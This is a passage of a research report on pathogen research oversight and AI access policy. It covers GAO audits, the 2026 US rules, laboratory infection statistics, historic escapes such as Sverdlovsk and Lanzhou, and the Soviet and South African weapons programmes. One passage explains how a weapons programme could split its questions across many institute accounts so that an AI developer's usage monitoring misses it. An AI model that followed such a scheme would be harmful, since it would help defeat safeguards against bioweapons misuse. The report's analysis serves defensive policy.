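GAO's reviews are convincing evidence that oversight of credentialed institutions has had large gaps, some lasting decades. They do not provide a rate of harm, because laboratories have not reported some incidents and nobody has counted the laboratories.

As far as anyone knows, most of the failures GAO described did not make anybody ill. A missing reporting rule makes accidents more likely to go unnoticed and may make later ones more likely, but it is not evidence of how often accidents happen.

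The audits also do not compare institutions with unvetted people. GAO reads inventories, inspection reports and minutes, and a person working alone in a garage has none of these. The many failings in GAO's reports therefore do not show that institutions are worse. GAO found these failings partly because institutions keep records that an auditor can check, which is itself an advantage if somebody checks them and agencies act on the results.

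The reviews are most useful for judging what a credential proves. It would be unwise to treat registration as proof of a clean record, given what happened at Texas A&M and that the regulator missed 11 of 21 failures to kill a pathogen.

### The rules in December 2026

American oversight of pathogen research was changing when GAO published its 2026 reports. In May 2025, an executive order told agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research until the White House had written a new policy. NIH suspended projects that June. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed on 20 July 2026. It replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

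| Rules | Who must follow them | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent regulations | Anyone who holds a listed agent, whoever pays for the work | In force |
| NIH Guidelines | NIH-supported institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | In force, but NIH plans to replace them |
| Policy on high-risk research, July 2026 | Researchers and institutions that receive federal life-science funds, and the agencies that fund them | Issued, with earlier suspensions continuing until agencies have guidance and a review body |
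| Draft NIH biosafety policy, August 2026 | NIH-supported institutions that work with biohazards, including natural human pathogens | Draft, with public comment closed on 19 October |

The July policy bans federal funding for research that could significantly harm society and that has, or is substantially likely to have, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A single independent body must review any research that might produce such an outcome and confirm that it falls outside the ban. The policy also bans funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern elsewhere abroad.

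Much still depends on the lead researcher, who must first decide whether a proposal is risky and confirm the decision in writing. The university then certifies it. The funding agency checks these statements, and the review body may audit up to 25% of those that declare no risk. A researcher whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours. If the work isn't recognised and reported, the researcher and the institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Texas A&M kept quiet for a year even though the rules already required immediate reporting, so a deadline alone may not achieve much, but random audits could catch an institution that hopes to avoid scrutiny.

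The review body partly addresses GAO's concern about independence, because the agency that wants to fund a project will no longer be the only one to judge it. It does much less about combined risk, because it will assess proposals one at a time and its duties do not include counting laboratories. Universities with federal funding must report once a year on risky work that others pay for, while the policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation. The new federal rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA also cover only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*.

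The official timetables differ. The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to write their guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 120 days for the guidance, which ended in November, and 90 days for the review body, which ended in October. By early December there was no clear public sign that either was in place, and the projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until both are.

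There are 40 of these projects, and about half involve tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Critics object that tuberculosis is an odd target for a policy about catastrophic risk because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, says in the article that the policy could turn out to be either too loose or too strict. His doubts are harder to dismiss than those of scientists who only want their funding back. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued that the government should pay for better facilities and training instead of banning useful research.

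NIH's draft biosafety policy would close a different gap. The current Guidelines apply to modified or synthetic genetic material, so they can miss work on equally dangerous natural pathogens. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them to all biohazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. Under the proposal, institutions would have to report any confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection and any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4. That would produce better figures for the institutions NIH supports, but a private company with no NIH money would remain outside the system.

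The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. Its rules apply once a federally funded scientist proposes to make such a design in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, but for now a scientist can ask a model for a design without any review under the policy. The developer's decision about who gets access may be the only check at that stage.

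## Infections and escapes from laboratories worldwide

GAO's audits gave no rate of harm for American laboratories, and few other countries collect national figures on laboratory accidents. Researchers have therefore searched journals, databases and news articles for accounts of laboratory-acquired infections, which people catch through laboratory work, and of escapes, in which a pathogen gets past containment. These collections include only accidents that somebody wrote about. Canada requires its licensed laboratories to report accidents, and its figures suggest how much the published accounts leave out.

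### Infections in published reports

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched for reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 94 with enough detail to use, which described 309 infections with 51 pathogens and eight deaths.

Most of the 309 infections came from ordinary microbes. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, accounted for 154 of them, including 109 from a single American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories, staff in clinical laboratories and some children who lived with them. Only three infections involved pathogens from the most dangerous group, which includes Ebola virus. Four of the eight deaths were from *Salmonella* or the bacterium that causes meningococcal disease, both of which laboratories commonly handle at BSL-2. Controls that apply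 only to the most notorious agents would fail to prevent much of this harm.

The team attributed 69% of infections to procedural errors, a broad label that covers poor training, the wrong protective equipment and careless handling, such as sniffing bacteria in a dish. Needlesticks and spills each caused about 7%. Academic laboratories had 38% of the infections, research laboratories 20% and hospital laboratories 9%, but the setting was unclear for a quarter.

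A second review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections in 250 reports, more than twice as many as the first review. The three additional years probably explain only part of the increase. The rest would come from finding or accepting more reports.

Research laboratories reported eight deaths and 276 of the 712 infections. Clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, reported five deaths and 227 infections. Needlesticks and poor use of protective equipment or containment were major risks in both. Research laboratories also often had trouble with decontamination, while clinical laboratories often had trouble handling samples. About 2.9% of the infections in research laboratories were fatal, compared with 2.2% in clinical laboratories, but there were so few deaths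 that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Both teams warned readers about the data. Blacksell and colleagues wrote that their figures might be only "the tip of the iceberg" and probably overrepresented severe cases. Some infections are also hard to trace to a laboratory. For example, a technician who caught COVID-19 in 2021 could have been infected at work or elsewhere.

The totals also depend on what reviewers count. Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections*, found that *Brucella* bacteria had caused 90.6% of infections since 1974. Nearly all of those *Brucella* infections came from one escape in Lanzhou, China, which caused 10,528 cases. The team had meant to count only laboratory staff and students, but most of the people infected in Lanzhou were neither. Without the Lanzhou cases, *Brucella*'s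 share would drop to about 19%. Blacksell and colleagues listed the Lanzhou escape separately and left it out of their total of 309 infections.

Which country looks most dangerous depends on whether one counts infections or incidents. In the 50-year review, China had 89% of the infections but 4% of the incidents, while the United States had 4% of the infections and 37.5% of the incidents.

### Canada's compulsory reports

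Canada sorts pathogens into four risk groups, from group 1, whose members rarely make people ill, to group 4, which includes Ebola virus. Laboratories need a licence to work with anything in group 2 or above, so the rules cover *Salmonella* and many other organisms that American select agent rules do not. Since the end of 2015, licence holders have had to report exposures, infections, losses and thefts to a national system called Laboratory Incident Notification Canada.

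*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents that year, affecting 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected infections. There were 1,052 active licences, so the rate was 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences, compared with 55.5 for 2016 to 2023. The increase could be chance, or laboratories may have become better at reporting.

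In 2024, laboratories cited human factors, meaning mistakes and cut corners, in 62% of incidents. They cited problems with written procedures in 38%, equipment in 34% and training in 32%. The percentages total more than 100% because laboratories can give several causes for one incident. In many incidents, staff opened a culture on an ordinary bench without knowing that it contained a dangerous pathogen, much as happens in American hospital laboratories that come across select agents by accident. Three-quarters of the people affected were technicians, with a median of 8.5 years' experience.

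Most laboratory exposures do not make anyone ill. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier et al., 2024) counted 781 people exposed in 361 incidents from 2016 to 2022, of whom eight had confirmed infections and 17 had suspected ones. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos et al., 2026) extended the count to 2024 and found 1,058 people affected. Of these, 36 (3.4%) had a confirmed or suspected infection, or a blood test that suggested one.

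Incident rates differ greatly between types of institution. The table's 2023 counts come from Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, and its longer-term averages come from the 2024 report. The 2023 rates are calculated from the counts.

| Sector | Licences, 2023 | Exposure incidents, 2023 | Incidents per 1,000 licences, 2023 | Average yearly rate, 2016–2023 |
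|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 216 | 32 | 148 | 106.9 |
| Hospital | 177 | 20 | 113 | 106.5 |
| Private companies | 533 | 4 | 8 | 11.5 |

Private companies held half of the licences and reported 4 of the 63 incidents. They may be more careful than universities, but they may also do less hazardous work under each licence, employ fewer people or report a smaller share of their incidents. A licence can cover a large hospital or a small firm, and the government does not collect staff numbers. Tran and colleagues (2026) therefore warned against treating such figures as measures of risk at work. An AI company could not safely conclude from the table that a drug company has fewer accidents than a university doing the same experiments.

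Compulsory reporting still misses some incidents. In 2023, inspectors visiting one site found unreported exposure incidents dating back as far as 2016. Nafees and colleagues said the extent of under-reporting was unknown.

From 2018 to 2022, the system also received one report of a stolen agent, which an institution filed after a student threatened to steal one. Officials followed up and found that no theft had happened. Like the American record, this is weak evidence about whether staff steal agents unnoticed.

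Canada's licensing categories include "do-it-yourself biology", for people who run their own experiments outside an institution. In principle, this would allow a comparison between individuals and institutions that is missing elsewhere. But Tran and colleagues excluded the category when they identified the sectors with the lowest incident rates, and it omits amateurs who never apply for a licence.

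### Why published counts are not rates

The Canadian reports give a rough idea of how many infections the published literature misses. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, described nine incidents that caused infections in those six years. Blacksell and colleagues found only three infections in Canada from 2000 to 2021. Even if all three happened after 2015, their search found no more than about a third of the infections that laboratories reported to the government.

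Publication also varies by country. Blacksell and colleagues found 238 infections in the United States, 79 times as many as in Canada, although the American population is about nine times as large. American laboratories are unlikely to be that much more dangerous. The *Salmonella* outbreak accounts for nearly half the American total, and much of the remaining difference probably reflects how much research each country does and how often people write up accidents.

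A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of person-years worked, where one person-year is one person observed for one year. The number of infections in a review depends on three things:

published infections = person-years × infections per person-year × share published

Dhawan and colleagues found 276 infections in research laboratories and 227 in clinical laboratories, but these counts don't show which workers face the higher risk. The counts also depend on how much work each group does and what share of its infections is published. Suppose, as an invented example, that research laboratories have 20,000 person-years of work and five infections per 1,000 person-years, and that 40% of infections are published. Clinical laboratories have 400,000 person-years and one infection per 1,000, and 10% are published. A reviewer would find 40 of the 100 research infections and 40 of the 400 clinical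 ones, and might conclude that the two groups were equally safe, although research workers face five times the risk. With different assumptions, clinical workers could face the higher risk.

Comparing accidents with each other, to see which ones turn into outbreaks, is one way around the missing denominator. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, by Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, compares 1,126 incidents, of which 148 led to outbreaks of five or more cases. Compared with research laboratories, the odds that an incident led to an outbreak were 3.5 times as high in academic laboratories and 2.5 times as high in clinical ones, according to CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths*. This gives some support to the idea that specialised institutions contain their accidents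 better. Higher containment levels were also associated with lower risk in some of the analysis, but they were not among the important predictors.

The strongest predictor of an outbreak was a failure to kill a pathogen fully before handling it. In 1955, for example, Cutter Laboratories, a licensed manufacturer in California, sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. The vaccine left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026).

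These comparisons still include only recorded incidents. A laboratory that fails to kill a pathogen may never find out if nobody falls ill, so the known failures are probably worse than typical ones. The findings also depend on the data used. In an earlier analysis of 487 incidents since 2000, *Modeling the risk of inadvertent laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Dhawan, Pan-gnum and colleagues (2025) found that the most dangerous group of pathogens raised the odds of a large outbreak nearly eightfold, whereas the larger study found only a weak link.

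### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

Blacksell and colleagues listed 16 escapes separately from the infections. The list includes four American cases from 2014 and 2015: the anthrax at CDC, the Dugway shipments, the contaminated flu sample and the forgotten smallpox. Their definition of an escape includes pathogens that left a safety cabinet but not the building. At least one entry is doubtful, a *Brucella* escape at an unknown American site in 2018, for which the team cited a newspaper article from 2015.

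Only five of the 16 entries give the number of people infected. One is a series of polio cases in India between 2000 and 2003, which the team linked to vaccine production. Three others involve SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within a year after that epidemic ended.

The first escape, in August 2003, infected a graduate student at the National University of Singapore who was studying West Nile virus in a BSL-3 laboratory. The student's samples also contained SARS virus. Investigators found poor records, faulty or missing equipment and too little training. None of the student's 84 contacts caught the disease.

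In December 2003 a military scientist in Taipei caught SARS while cleaning up a leaking bag of waste in a BSL-4 laboratory. He was in a hurry to leave on a trip, disinfected the spill badly and did not wear the right protection. He then flew to a conference in Singapore while infected. Investigators from the World Health Organization (WHO) found that staff worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and that the laboratory had no procedure for reporting incidents. The authorities quarantined at least 74 contacts, and nobody else caught the disease.

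The escapes in Beijing were worse. Two students at China's National Institute of Virology caught SARS in February 2004, apparently after one of them failed to kill the virus in a sample and contaminated a microscope room. A third student, who did not work with SARS, fell ill in March, and nobody has established how she caught it. She travelled home by train and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. A postdoctoral researcher at the institute also fell ill in April. In all, 11 people caught SARS, seven of them outside the institute, and officials quarantined 747.

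*Epidemiological indicators* notes that a joint WHO-China report left out the two February infections. Both students had been in hospital that month, so the institute may have known about the infections well before the April outbreak. If it had reported them promptly, officials might have inspected the laboratories before the third student fell ill.

All three escapes came from recognised institutes, one of which worked at the highest containment level. Quarantine and contact tracing probably helped keep the outbreaks small, but hospitals and health authorities did most of that work. An institute could help most at that stage by reporting quickly, and the one in Beijing apparently did not.

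### Brucellosis from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou

The largest escape on the list began in the summer of 2019 at a state-owned plant in Lanzhou that made *Brucella* vaccine for animals. The plant used expired disinfectant, so its waste gas still contained live bacteria. The wind carried them to a nearby veterinary research institute and the surrounding neighbourhoods. Doctors detected the first infections that November. A year later, the city had tested 68,571 people and recorded 10,528 cases.

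This figure comes from blood tests and includes some people who had no symptoms. No deaths were reported. Even so, the escape reached far more people than any other on the list. The bacterium was a vaccine strain, weakened for use in animals but still able to infect people. Calling it weakened made it sound safer than it was, as with the plague strain that killed Malcolm Casadaban in Chicago.

The plant had a government licence to make the vaccine, and the authorities revoked it after the escape. In similar accidents at other sites, 51 animal health workers in the same province tested positive in 2017 after working with another *Brucella* vaccine, and so did 61 workers at a company in Chongqing in 2020. A vaccine plant grows far more bacteria than a research laboratory, so one neglected step can affect a whole district.

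In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey, England, that a vaccine company shared with a government-backed research institute. The virus leaked from a damaged drain between the two, and construction vehicles carried contaminated mud to nearby farms. People at the site had known about the damage but had not repaired it. The company and the institute were both authorised to hold the virus. Each blamed the other for the leak, and investigators could not establish which of them the virus came from.

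### The influenza of 1977

A laboratory or vaccine trial may also have started a worldwide epidemic. In May 1977, a type of H1N1 influenza that had disappeared two decades earlier reappeared in north-eastern China. It soon spread to the Soviet Union and then around the world. It mostly caused mild illness in people under 21, who were too young to have been exposed to it before.

The virus was closely related to strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so one that had circulated unnoticed for 27 years should have changed much more. The most likely explanation is that it had spent most of that time in a freezer.

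There are two main accounts of how the 1977 H1N1 flu virus got out. One is that it may have escaped by accident from a laboratory or vaccine plant. An outbreak of a related virus at Fort Dix, an American army base, had renewed interest in H1N1 vaccines in 1976, which would have been a reason to thaw old samples. The other is that scientists may have given people a live vaccine that they had not weakened enough. Many samples from 1977 grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait that scientists gave to live vaccine strains. But some samples lacked this trait, and nobody has identified a vaccine trial that started the epidemic.

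Chinese and Soviet virologists rejected the idea of an accident. Others suggested that the virus had survived in an animal or in ice. In 2006 researchers reported finding influenza in water from Siberian lakes, which seemed to support this, but critics showed in 2008 that the virus in those samples had come from a laboratory. A natural origin now looks unlikely. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues describe the vaccine trial explanation as a hypothesis, yet also call the epidemic the only documented one to result directly from research. The evidence better supports calling it a hypothesis. If either of the main accounts is right, the virus probably came from a recognised institution, though nobody has established which one.

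The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. WHO's scientific advisory group considers spread from animals the best-supported explanation, but it did not receive all the information it asked for, so it has not ruled out a laboratory accident.

### Why almost all recorded escapes come from institutions

Of the 16 escapes that Blacksell and colleagues listed, 11 came from research or university laboratories, four from vaccine plants, and one from a laboratory of unknown type. The 1979 anthrax accident at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, which is too early for their list, came from a military institution.

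Almost all work with dangerous pathogens happens in institutions, so these escapes do not show that institutions are more dangerous than individuals. The lack of recorded escapes from home laboratories does not show that individuals are safe either. If institutions did 99.9% of the hazardous work, and individuals caused ten times as many escapes for the same amount of work, individuals would still cause only about 1% of all escapes. A list of 16 escapes would then include none of theirs about 85% of the time. An escape from an amateur's laboratory would also be harder to recognise because of the lack of records.

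The worldwide record therefore cannot establish whether an institution or an individual would have fewer accidents doing the same work, but it does show that recognised institutions can cause large outbreaks without anyone intending harm. If an AI model helped an approved laboratory run twice as many hazardous experiments, with the same risk in each, the expected number of accidents would double. Checking who the scientists are would not prevent that increase, but better training and procedures might, since failures in these account for most infections with a known cause.

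## Weapons programmes inside recognised scientific institutes

Better training and procedures can make an honest laboratory safer, but they offer no protection if the government that licenses it wants it to make weapons. A credential shows that an institute is in good standing with its government, which is reassuring only if the government's intentions are peaceful. The Soviet Union and apartheid South Africa both hid weapons programmes in laboratories that looked civilian, and outsiders took more than 15 years to learn what most of these laboratories were doing.

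Both countries had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty now covers 189 countries but has no independent body to inspect them.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was planning a much larger weapons programme when it signed the treaty. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the plan largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. Soviet leaders had suppressed genetics until 1964 in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology.

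Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership to pay for modern biology by stressing its military uses. He reportedly said nobody would fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that he was the programme's most influential backer, and several said he had no personal interest in weapons.

A secret Soviet order in 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and called for a new organisation, Biopreparat. A second order, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, it operated as a civilian drug and vaccine company with about 40 sites, and its staff divided their work about equally between weapons and cures. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a wider count of nearly 50 institutes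 and plants under civilian cover, including some belonging to the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. The defence ministry had five more of its own.

The cover story worked well because much of it was true, and anyone who checked would have found that Biopreparat did develop medicines. Vetting its staff would not have helped much either. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some found these briefings crude, but others could sincerely have described their work as national defence. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the military planned to use the weapons.

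Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, defected in 1989, when Biopreparat was about 16 years old. A University of Maryland (2013) presentation dates his defection to October, while Zilinskas dates it to March. American and British experts toured several of the institutes in January 1991. Their hosts tried to hide the evidence, but the visitors knew from Pasechnik what to look for and left convinced that the work was offensive. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, but senior officials under Vladimir Putin have since said that the programme was purely defensive.

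### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

Western governments had an earlier clue in April and May 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city.

In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented the official explanation, bad meat, in the United States. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and said that everyone who died had caught intestinal anthrax. According to the National Security Archive, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had doubted the American explanation when he first reviewed the intelligence. He and several colleagues attended the doctors' presentations and found their account plausible, but wanted more evidence.

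*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes visits to the city in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had taken the hospital and public health records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate relatives. The team removed three people from the list because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, giving 66 deaths. It also documented 11 survivors. Some accounts give more than 100 deaths, but the team thought the list might include most or all of the people who died.

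The team used the interviews to establish where 66 of the patients had been when they were infected. Of these, 60 had lived, worked or attended army reserve classes in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line. The five reservists lived and worked outside the strip, and their classes there had started on 2 April. The wind blew along the strip that day but hardly ever during the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the compound on 2 April. This is convincing because cases caused by contaminated meat would not have lined up with the wind.

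Officials at the site said they had been developing a vaccine and knew of no escape. Meselson and colleagues did not establish what the site had been doing or what caused the release. Zilinskas says the site's main function was to mass-produce pathogens for weapons. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter, but he worked for Biopreparat, not the military, so he may have heard this second-hand.

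If Zilinskas is right, Compound 19 was the site of both a deliberate violation of the treaty and a fatal accident, and the need to hide the violation made the accident harder to deal with. Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until nine days after the release. The authorities then warned people about uninspected meat and burned any they found at roadblocks. They also offered vaccination and antibiotics, which would have helped whatever the source, but military staff took little or no part in the medical response. Any laboratory may be tempted to conceal an accident, as the one in Beijing apparently did with its first SARS infections, but a secret weapons plant can hardly report one without exposing its weapons work.

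### Project Coast

South Africa's programme was much smaller. The apartheid military started it in 1981 under the code name Project Coast and ended it in 1993 (Gould, 2005, *South Africa’s chemical and biological warfare programme 1981*). The military wanted new incapacitating agents, covert weapons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for its troops in Angola. The protective equipment was defensive and legal, so Project Coast also mixed legitimate work with weapons work.

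The military doctor Wouter Basson drove the programme. Much of the work took place in front companies that looked like private businesses but depended on military money. Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, near Pretoria, did the biological work and presented itself as a contract research firm, while Delta G Scientific worked on chemicals. A foreign supplier that checked either company would have found a real laboratory staffed by qualified scientists.

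Britain and the United States raised concerns with the South African government in the 1990s, but the public learned most of the details by accident. In January 1997 police arrested Basson on suspicion of drug dealing, and investigators then found trunks of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, held public hearings on the programme in 1998, about 17 years after it began. Basson denied wrongdoing, and in 2002 a court acquitted him of all charges.

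*Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) draws on evidence from Basson's trial and is partly a warning about inadequate supervision. Basson formally reported to a military management committee, but the Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that military commanders had approved and paid for work they did not understand and had not tried to understand. An outsider who asked whether the programme had an oversight committee would have been told truthfully that it did, but would not have learned that the commanders approving the work did not understand it.

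Foreign governments came to trust South Africa again without a full account of Project Coast. Rappert and Gould conclude in *Verification and Transparency* that openness about the programme was not the key to confidence in the country's commitment to the treaty. A country's good standing may therefore be poor evidence of how much anyone knows about its laboratories.

### States that the US accuses today

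In a report on compliance with arms control agreements, the U.S. State Department (2025) assessed that North Korea had a "dedicated" and "national-level" offensive biological weapons programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The department has said for several years that Russia also has an offensive programme. Its findings on China and Iran are less definite. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department was concerned about research in Iran and about Chinese military work on biology and toxins, some of which used AI.

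All four governments deny having biological weapons, and Russia makes similar accusations against the United States and Ukraine. According to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026), a Russian general said in June that newly released American documents included a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied the pathogens that cause plague, anthrax and Ebola. But laboratories in many countries, including registered entities in the United States, study these pathogens for public health reasons, so a list of organisms is poor evidence of a weapons programme.

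American accusations deserve some caution as well, because the public report leaves out classified evidence and the government has been wrong before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of using a toxin weapon called "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists showed that the samples were bee droppings full of pollen. He also doubted his government about Sverdlovsk, where it was right, and in both cases he found out by examining physical evidence.

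That kind of evidence is hard to get from Russia. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that its military biological institutes and anti-plague institutes were still closed to outsiders. In October 2026 an employee's death at a plague research institute led to conflicting official accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). These accounts illustrate how little an outsider can learn from official statements, though the death itself is not a sign of weapons work.

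### Whether states need a company's model

One might object that tiered access was never meant to stop governments. The Soviet Union built its programme without AI, and a state today can hire experts, train its own models or download one with public weights. Programmes already this capable may also gain relatively little from AI, as Chan and colleagues argued. On this view, a company that worries about governments is wasting effort it could put into stopping lone attackers.

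The objection is right that refusing an account would not stop a determined government, but the history of the Soviet programme casts doubt on the claim that states have all the expertise they need. According to Zilinskas, the programme was stagnating in the late 1960s, probably because senior officers preferred nuclear weapons and Lysenko had held back Soviet biology. It revived after Ovchinnikov, who had extensive contacts in the West, promoted methods that Western scientists had developed. Former Soviet planners also said the military was eager to copy almost any American technology. A shortage of knowledge can slow even a superpower, and a model that answers expert questions could help fill the gap.

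Smaller programmes might gain more from AI. Project Coast relied on a few companies and one dominant manager, and a government in that position today would have far fewer experts than Biopreparat did. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI and cheaper biotechnology are giving new actors capabilities that only state programmes used to have. These actors could include poorer states as well as private groups.

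The objection also conflates preventing access with declining to provide it. A company may be unable to keep a government from getting a capable model somewhere, but it can still decline to supply its best model, with looser safeguards, to an institute that works for a weapons programme. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed for new weapons. States are among the actors most likely to want such help, so a company that takes this threshold seriously can't leave the risk from states for others to handle.

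### Vetting institutes in other countries

A company that accepts customers worldwide, as OpenAI now does for its life-science model, has to decide how much a foreign credential is worth. A front exists to pass the usual checks, which limits what those checks can achieve. The odds that an approved institute is a front are:

odds after the check = odds before × (share of fronts that pass ÷ share of honest institutes that pass)

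Suppose that 1 in 50 applicants from some country hides weapons work (the figure is invented). If the company checks licences, publications and a letter from the ministry, perhaps 90% of the fronts will pass, as will 90% of the honest institutes, so the chance that an approved customer is a front is still 1 in 50. If the company also monitors how customers use the model and catches half of the remaining fronts without wrongly excluding anyone, the chance falls to about 1 in 100.

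Monitoring has an advantage because it examines what the customer does, which a ministry's letter can't change. It would still miss a lot, because a modern programme could divide its questions among dozens of institutes, as the Soviet programme divided its work, so that each account looked like ordinary research on vaccines or crop disease. A company would have to compare accounts across institutes to notice a pattern.

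Visits also have limits, because opening one building proves little about the others. In August 1972 the United States let four Soviet officials see former weapons laboratories that it was converting to cancer research. The health minister who led the group complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could still suspect that the Americans had moved the work to universities and companies, and their own government was about to do something similar. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat were more revealing because a defector had told the inspectors what to look for.

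Refusing every applicant from an accused country, though simpler, would shut out many scientists who work on ordinary medicine and make the company depend on intelligence it can't check. It would also miss any government that nobody has accused yet. The United States had an offensive biological weapons programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969.

A better test is whether anyone independent of the government could expose an institute that lied. Most of the exposure in these cases came from defectors, pathologists who kept their notes, a police investigation and a truth commission, and much of it was possible only after the governments responsible had fallen. American laboratories can lie too, but auditors, courts, journalists and campaigners have some chance of finding out, as the Sunshine Project did at Texas A&M. Where scientists can't speak freely and nobody outside the government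 can inspect their laboratories, a company has good reason to give an official credential very little weight and to limit what an approved customer can do with the model.

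## Attacks and laboratories outside the regulated system

Vetting makes people safer only if the applicants it rejects are more dangerous than the ones it admits. The most obvious evidence about dangerous outsiders comes from records of biological terrorism and crime, and from laboratories that operated without permission. But several of the best-known perpetrators had credentials of some kind, so they don't represent outsiders well.

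### A century of biological crimes

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) collects public accounts of people who used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in biological agents. The 2001 revision covers the twentieth century, so it ends just before the anthrax letters. Carus investigated 269 allegations and confirmed 180 that did not involve governments. Most of these were threats or hoaxes.

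| What the perpetrator did | Terrorists | Criminals | Motive unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used an agent or tried to | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent but did not use it | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

The attacks made 881 people ill, ten of whom died. Criminals with private motives caused all ten deaths, and no terrorist in the collection is known to have killed anyone with a biological agent.

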